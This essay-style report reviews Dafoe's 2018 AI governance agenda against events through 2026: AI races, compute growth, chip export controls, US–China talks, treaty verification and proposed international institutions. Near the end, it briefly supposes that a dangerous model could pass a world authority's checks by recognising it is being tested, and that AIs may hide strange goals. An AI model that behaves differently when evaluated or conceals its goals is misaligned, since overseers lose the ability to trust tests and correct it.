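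Dafoe asked what might spark or escalate a race, and suggested a "Sputnik moment". He wrote in a footnote that the closest so far, mostly for people in East Asia, was the victory of DeepMind's AlphaGo at the board game Go. The best candidate for an American Sputnik moment came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasoned nearly as well as OpenAI's best public one. On 27 January Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and Trump called it a wake-up call.

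But Trump had signed the order that commissioned the Action Plan on 23 January, four days before the crash. OpenAI and its partners had announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres, on 21 January. DeepSeek gave supporters of these policies a good argument and probably made Washington keener on American open-weight models. I would not put it in the same class as Sputnik, which led to a new agency and a change of direction, because DeepSeek mostly strengthened a course the government had already chosen.

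### Does talk of a race create one?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of an AI race is dangerous even if there is no race, because it encourages fear and discourages cooperation, and that it could start a real one. Dafoe cites them in a footnote but keeps using the word "race". In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence that the Chinese state was racing to build superintelligence, and that Americans who assumed it was might bring about such a race. China's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 fits his view, since it concentrates on spreading AI through industry and public services.

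*Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a related case about self-interest. It argues that supporters of racing are wrong to treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In the paper's view, they overestimate the prize and overlook that racing makes the other side more likely to race.

By contrast, Dafoe later argued that military and economic competition forces societies to adopt useful technology. His main example in the 80,000 Hours interview is Japan, which gave up firearms for about 200 years under the Tokugawa shoguns but could do so only while stronger countries left it alone. After Commodore Perry arrived with American steamships and cannon in 1853, Japan went through 15 years of upheaval and then modernised as fast as it could.

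The example is better evidence that competition forces countries to adopt a technology than that it forces them to be reckless with it, since Japan needed steamships but did not need unsafe ones. Dafoe also says that competition works largely through people's expectations of it, because wars are rare. If so, a mistaken belief about a rival can put as much pressure on a government as a true one, and Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's objection still applies under Dafoe's own theory.

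### How fast compute grew

Dafoe listed compute among the inputs to AI progress that researchers should measure, along with talent, data, insight and money. He cited a finding by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, that the compute used in the largest training runs had been doubling every 3.5 months. Seven more years at that rate would have meant 24 doublings, which would have multiplied compute by about 17 million.

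No developer could have afforded to keep doubling the compute used in its largest training runs every 3.5 months. Dafoe cites an estimate that computing power per dollar was doubling every three to five years. Even at three years, a developer that spent $1 million on a training run in 2018 would have had to spend more than $3 trillion on one in 2025 to stay on that trend.

Doubling every six months means fourfold growth a year, or about 16,000-fold growth in seven years. The research group Epoch AI measured a similar rate in *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year* (2024). Dafoe was right that compute was worth measuring, and he made no failed prediction, because he reported the faster trend only as a fact about the past.

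Compute explains less of recent progress than these figures suggest. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" (December 2026) that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high, so outside measurements are open to some doubt. He still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find better algorithms.

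### Chip export controls

Dafoe asked about ways of "closing AI research or assets (like compute)" and about the legal tools a state might use. He didn't name export controls on chips, which became the main American tool, although there was a precedent in 2015, when the US government refused to let Intel sell processors for Chinese supercomputers.

In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of the equipment for making advanced chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which stayed within the rules because it had slower connections between chips. The department banned sales of the H800 to China in October 2023, and Nvidia then designed the weaker H20. In December 2024 the department added controls on the fast memory that AI chips need.

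The Trump administration then stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and agreed in July to allow them again. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government got 25% of the proceeds. The Commerce Department issued a rule in January 2026 replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for such chips.

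DeepSeek's success is poor evidence that the controls failed, though it is often cited as proof. The company trained the model underlying R1 on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until late 2023. The widely repeated cost of about $5.6 million covered only the final training run. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Smuggling also weakened the controls. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024.

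*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. By a rough calculation, a lab with a tenth of its rival's compute could then match the rival's current model about 15 months later, provided it learned the better methods. Chip controls can therefore delay a rival, but they can't secure a permanent lead. The best Chinese open-weight models were some months behind the American frontier in late 2026. The controls probably account for part of that gap, though nobody knows how large it would have been without them.

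### From open research to closed labs

In 2018 researchers did most basic AI work in the open. Dafoe wrote that this could plausibly change if people came to see AI as catastrophically dangerous, or as a strategic military or economic asset. Firms made this change before governments did. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, design and training data, citing competition and safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats secrecy as one of the downsides of racing, because it makes public debate about the risks harder.

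Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, took the opposite approach for a while and published the weights of strong models, so anyone could run and alter them. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on one independent index in December 2026, according to Sebastian Raschka's "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?". But Alibaba kept the weights of its new flagship model private, as Bloomberg reported in "Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals" (November 2026). This report's verdict on closing is "happened in part".

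Dafoe thought that if a race was likely and a close race was more dangerous, it would arguably be better for leaders to stop their capabilities from spreading. His own later work undermines the idea that a close race is more dangerous. Gan goes further and finds that complete openness would slow labs to the pace a common rule would set. If every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear all the extra danger its research created. Gan admits that real openness is much less complete, because releases come late and labs keep some research private. His calculation also leaves out the help that published weights give to people who want to misuse a model.

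### Securitization

Dafoe asked how likely governments were to treat AI research as a matter of national security before transformative capabilities arrived, and how companies would respond. American officials have since moved a long way toward doing so without taking over the labs. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that an August meeting at the White House produced a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models.

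Anthropic wanted assurances from the Pentagon that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation, but in September 2026 an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. According to "Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld" (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. That reasoning could apply to any lab that keeps control of how its models behave.

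In December 2026 The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography and leave further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. This is close to what Dafoe meant by securitization. The companies' reply, "Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography" (December 2026), announced restricted access to the findings and new safeguards, but no pause. Private firms still decide most of what they research and publish, so securitization is partial. Dafoe deserves credit for asking about securitization early, though he gave no probability.

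### AI nationalism

Dafoe said that worries about missing out on AI's profits, or about losing technology to China, could lead states to support national champions. States have since given such support. The US government bought about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, and the European Commission plans seven large AI computing centres for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's "EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team" (November 2026). States also recruit their companies for national projects. *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives* (Long, 2025) describes a meeting between 24 technology companies and American officials about the Genesis Mission, a programme to bring AI into government science.

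China's government discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip after the United States allowed its sale to China again. Dafoe had asked how much China would gain from its ability to exclude foreign competitors. By 2025, the government was using that ability to create demand for Chinese chips, even though China's AI companies wanted the American ones.

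## International cooperation and the institutions proposed for it

States that are racing could in principle agree to stop. Dafoe conjectured that cooperation on transformative AI is more likely under six conditions:

- Shared interest. All sides see great risks in having no agreement, or great gains in having one, and little benefit in acting alone.
- Trust. The parties already have a good relationship.
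- Consensus. They agree on what counts as compliance, which is easier if the terms are simple, appealing and stable.
- Verification. They can check compliance easily, publicly and quickly.
- Low risk from cheating. A side that keeps its word loses little if the other doesn't, for example because cheating takes a long time to pay off or because the technology favours defence.
- Low temptation. Neither side has much else to gain by cheating.

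In 2018 Dafoe thought AI compared badly with other fields on consensus, verification, the risk from cheating and the temptation to cheat. He thought it could do better on shared interest, if governments came to see an existential risk in unrestricted racing. It could also do better on trust, because China and the West had a "relatively cooperative" relationship compared with the rivals in other arms races. That was fair as a comparison with the Cold War, but relations were already getting worse, and he mentions Trump's trade war six pages earlier.

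### Talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the Americans sent technical experts, but the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In July 2026, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* still called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two governments. The talks lapsed when Trump took office, so at the end of 2025 there was little trust or sense of shared interest.

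Anthropic's new model, Mythos, revived the shared interest. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that the model alarmed both governments, and that officials discussed an emergency channel before Trump visited Beijing in May. Trump and Xi agreed there to start official talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations. Later that month, the governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

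Trump and Xi met again in November, in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement he described covers much more than nuclear weapons. Two days before the meeting, neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

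The governments got this far without trusting each other. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), a participant in unofficial talks describes a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". The same week as the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Trust therefore seems less important than Dafoe suggested, at least for modest agreements. His own example of successful arms control, the work that led towards the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, also involved two governments that deeply distrusted each other.

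The United States and China still agree on few terms, and they use different names for their talks. The American announcement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) calls them the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese announcement uses "AI". Before the first session, the consultant Paul Triolo expected the two sides to start by defining basic terms such as "frontier model", according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Chinese officials worry that the United States regulates its most advanced models too little, and Bessent worries about people using Chinese models in cyberattacks. A Chinese critic quoted by Asia Times thinks Washington is using the talks to set global rules in its own favour.

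### Checking compliance

Dafoe hoped that technical research could make agreements easier to verify. There is now a good deal of this research. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem in two. Inspectors have to check that the large-scale computing developers declare follows the rules, and that nobody is doing more of it undeclared, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. The paper proposes six layers of checks:

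- security features inside AI chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, how much power the chips use
- protection and rewards for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff, perhaps with better lie detection
- ordinary spying

Each layer could catch violations without the others, so a violator would have to get past all six. But nobody had yet built or seriously tested much of the hardware and software. States could start using whistleblowers and interviews soonest, though nobody knows how well they would work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly finds that the main treaty proposals depend on technical mechanisms that do not yet exist in usable form.

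Hidden data centres are the hardest part. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites reliably find sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It identified the buildings for only 15% of the chips, but it was looking only for large sites.

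A site at the limit of what satellites can find, with 10,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed, could perform 10²⁶ operations in a little under ten months. According to Jared Kaplan, most Claude models released in 2026 took less than that to train. The owner would also need computing power for the experiments that precede such a run, unless it had learned the methods from others. The same chips can achieve more each year as algorithms improve.

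Koopmanschap and Barten therefore put more hope in tracking new chips from the factory. Only three companies make the fast memory these chips need, and one company, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines. If no new chips could go missing, inspectors would only have to find those hidden before the agreement began, though that stock grows every year that states wait to reach one.

A treaty might also have to limit research, because better algorithms reduce the need for chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) looks at how inspectors could check such limits, and warns that its findings could help people evade them. Proposed methods for verification have improved since 2018, but no state could yet rely on them to enforce a limit on training.

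### Why states agreed to so little

The risk from cheating has grown. Dafoe thought it would be low if cheating took a long time to pay off and if everybody could predict that AI would not be transformative soon. At the end of 2025 neither condition held, and many forecasters have shortened their timelines since. If one state kept to a limit and its rival secretly broke it, the first could fall badly behind in months. Both governments are also strongly tempted to cheat, since they see AI as a source of wealth and military power.

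The agreements between the United States and China mostly avoid this problem. If the United States warns China about a dangerous incident and China never does the same, the United States loses little. Neither government seems to want a machine to decide on a nuclear launch, so neither would gain much by breaking the Lima statement. A limit on AI training would be different, because a country that cheated could gain a great deal and might not be caught.

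Dafoe's conditions therefore fit what happened fairly well. He was right about the four obstacles, which remain. The shared interest he hoped for has emerged in part, because both governments now fear serious incidents, though neither acts as if racing threatened human survival. The cooperative relationship he counted on was gone by the end of 2025, and the improvement in relations in 2026 is fragile.

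### From norms to institutions

Dafoe ranks forms of cooperation by how explicit they are. Norms are shared ideas about what states must not do and how others will respond if they do. They can arise without a signed agreement, but they tend to be crude. Agreements put expectations in writing. Treaties define compliance and enforcement more precisely, and are harder to negotiate. Institutions add a permanent staff that can settle unclear cases, check compliance and sometimes enforce it. Dafoe writes that cooperation often starts with norms and then moves to more explicit forms.

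He described four kinds of institution, from weakest to strongest:

- A safety agency would set standards. Dafoe called it "almost certainly worth pursuing and feasible", and thought it crucial because states need a common idea of what compliance means.
- An inspectorate, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, would also check compliance, rule on breaches and authorise states to impose sanctions.
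- An enforcer would have enough power of its own to make states comply.
- A development authority would control the technology itself and have a monopoly on it. American officials proposed one for atomic energy in 1946, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan.

None of the four exists for AI. The table shows what does, along with one British proposal.

| Arrangement | Binding? | Verifies? | Enforces? |
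|---|---|---|---|
| Summit declarations, 2023–2026 | No | No | No |
| AI safety and security institutes and their network | No | Test models, largely with developers' consent | No |
| International AI Safety Report | No | No | No |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | On states that ratify it, once in force | States report on themselves | No |
| UN scientific panel and global dialogue | No | No | No |
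| Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons, 2024 | No | No | No |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, 2026 | No | No | No |
| Manchester Compact (proposed) | Not settled | Independent checks proposed | Not settled |

The first summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, produced the declaration with the most ambitious language. It warned of possible catastrophic harm, and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed it along with the European Union. In Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign a statement that contained much less about safety. The New Delhi summit in February 2026 produced another voluntary declaration, which the United States and China both endorsed.

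The institutes come closest to Dafoe's safety agency, because they develop tests and run some of them together. But they are national bodies, China is not in their network, and no government has to accept their results. In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, summarises research and makes no policy recommendations.

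In September 2024 the Council of Europe opened for signature its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention lets states exclude their national security work, and it had not entered into force by the end of 2025. The UN General Assembly created its panel and dialogue in August 2025 and limited both to non-military AI. In February 2026 it approved the panel's 40 members over American objections.

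The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed the Manchester Compact in "We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI" (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026). It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham plans to pursue it during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Trump has already told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposes global regulation that could hold AI back, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

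The strongest AI rules covering several countries are regional. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 binds companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, and the European Commission can fine them. The Act doesn't restrain states' military AI, which is what great powers would be racing to develop.

Dafoe didn't predict that any of the four institutions he proposed would exist by now. It is too early to judge his claim that a safety agency is feasible, but the main obstacle looks political, since Britain set up a capable national institute within months.

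### Security, freedom and wealth

Even countries willing to cooperate would have to decide what institutions to build. Dafoe saw a tension between security and autonomy, by which he meant freedom and national sovereignty. Stopping every dangerous project might require central control of AI development, or extensive surveillance with the power to shut projects down. A tyrant could use the same powers. He asked for the "least infringing possible" arrangement.

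Research on verification has produced the most concrete answers. Baker and colleagues propose monitoring only those who use thousands of AI chips for months, which would exempt ordinary users and small firms. The proposal also calls for analysing the data without exposing anyone's models or code, and for requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. As algorithms improve, though, inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller projects to catch the same capabilities, so fewer users and firms would be exempt.

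Dafoe also thought people might be more willing to promise to share AI's wealth before anyone had it. People care less about distant losses, an extra billion matters less to someone who is already very rich, and nobody yet knows who the winners will be. He later helped write *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe and colleagues, 2020), which turns the idea into a contract. In its example, a firm would give away 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above that. A firm with profits equal to 2% of world output would owe about a tenth of them. The clause would cost a loss-making lab nothing today, but no frontier lab has announced signing one.

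OpenAI made a different promise in 2019, when it limited investors' returns, to 100 times their investment for the first round, and promised everything above the limits to its non-profit parent. In October 2025 it removed the limits and gave the non-profit about 26% of the company, with a right to more shares if the company's value rises enough. That stake is worth a great deal, but the non-profit would have received far more of an enormous windfall under the old rules. OpenAI had made its promise early, as Dafoe recommended, but abandoned it once the stakes were high, so early promises also need to be hard to undo.

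Statements of principle gained much wider support. In *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), Jobin, Ienca and Vayena found 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines. Many shared values such as transparency, fairness and privacy, but they differed on what these meant in practice. All 193 members of UNESCO adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. None of the three signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and scientific consensus that it was safe.

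Dafoe wanted a simple vision of AI's benefits that would encourage people to cooperate, and wrote that "it is foolish to squabble over relative gains" if this makes safe development less likely. He suggested a name for this vision only in a footnote, "Paretotopia?", after the Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. The best-known attempt since then is *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), in which Dario Amodei describes cures for most diseases and rapid growth in poor countries. But Amodei also wants a coalition of democracies to secure a lead in AI first and then offer others a share of the benefits. Readers in China might see this plan as little more than the competition for relative gains that Dafoe warned against.

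### Is global coordination enough?

Dafoe still held his 2018 view that the right institutions are close to necessary and sufficient after he moved to industry. In 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that global coordination is "almost a necessary and sufficient condition". If researchers solved 90% of the alignment problem, so that AI did what people want up to a certain level of power, a coordinated world could stop at that level. If they solved all of it but the great powers remained rivals, each would have obedient AI to use against the others, and the result could still be a disastrous war.

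The argument that coordination is sufficient assumes too much, because governments can agree with one another and be wrong. A world authority could unanimously approve a dangerous model that behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested. The authority could also become the robust totalitarianism that Dafoe fears, or serve its members at the expense of everyone else. Dafoe's coordinated world acts "with wisdom and prudence", so he could reply that a wise authority would avoid all this, but then the argument depends heavily on wisdom as well as coordination.

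Things could go well without coordination, although the argument that it is necessary does show that they could go badly. Alignment might be easy, and companies have commercial reasons to work on it. One country or coalition might get far enough ahead to be careful, a possibility Dafoe raises in the agenda. The world has also lived with nuclear weapons since 1945 without a global authority to control them. Dafoe thinks the expected harm from the gambles leaders took with those weapons may exceed the damage of the world wars. If he is right, rivalry was a terrible risk that happened to turn out well, which makes coordination very valuable but far from necessary.

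Dafoe also discusses the possibility that very capable AIs will bargain well enough to settle conflicts humans cannot. For example, rival powers might have their AIs jointly build a third AI, which both sides could check for hidden loyalties, and let it decide. He doubts that this will happen automatically, because AIs may have stranger goals than humans and hide them better. Even if it did, states would still have to get through the years before such an AI existed, and agree to obey it.
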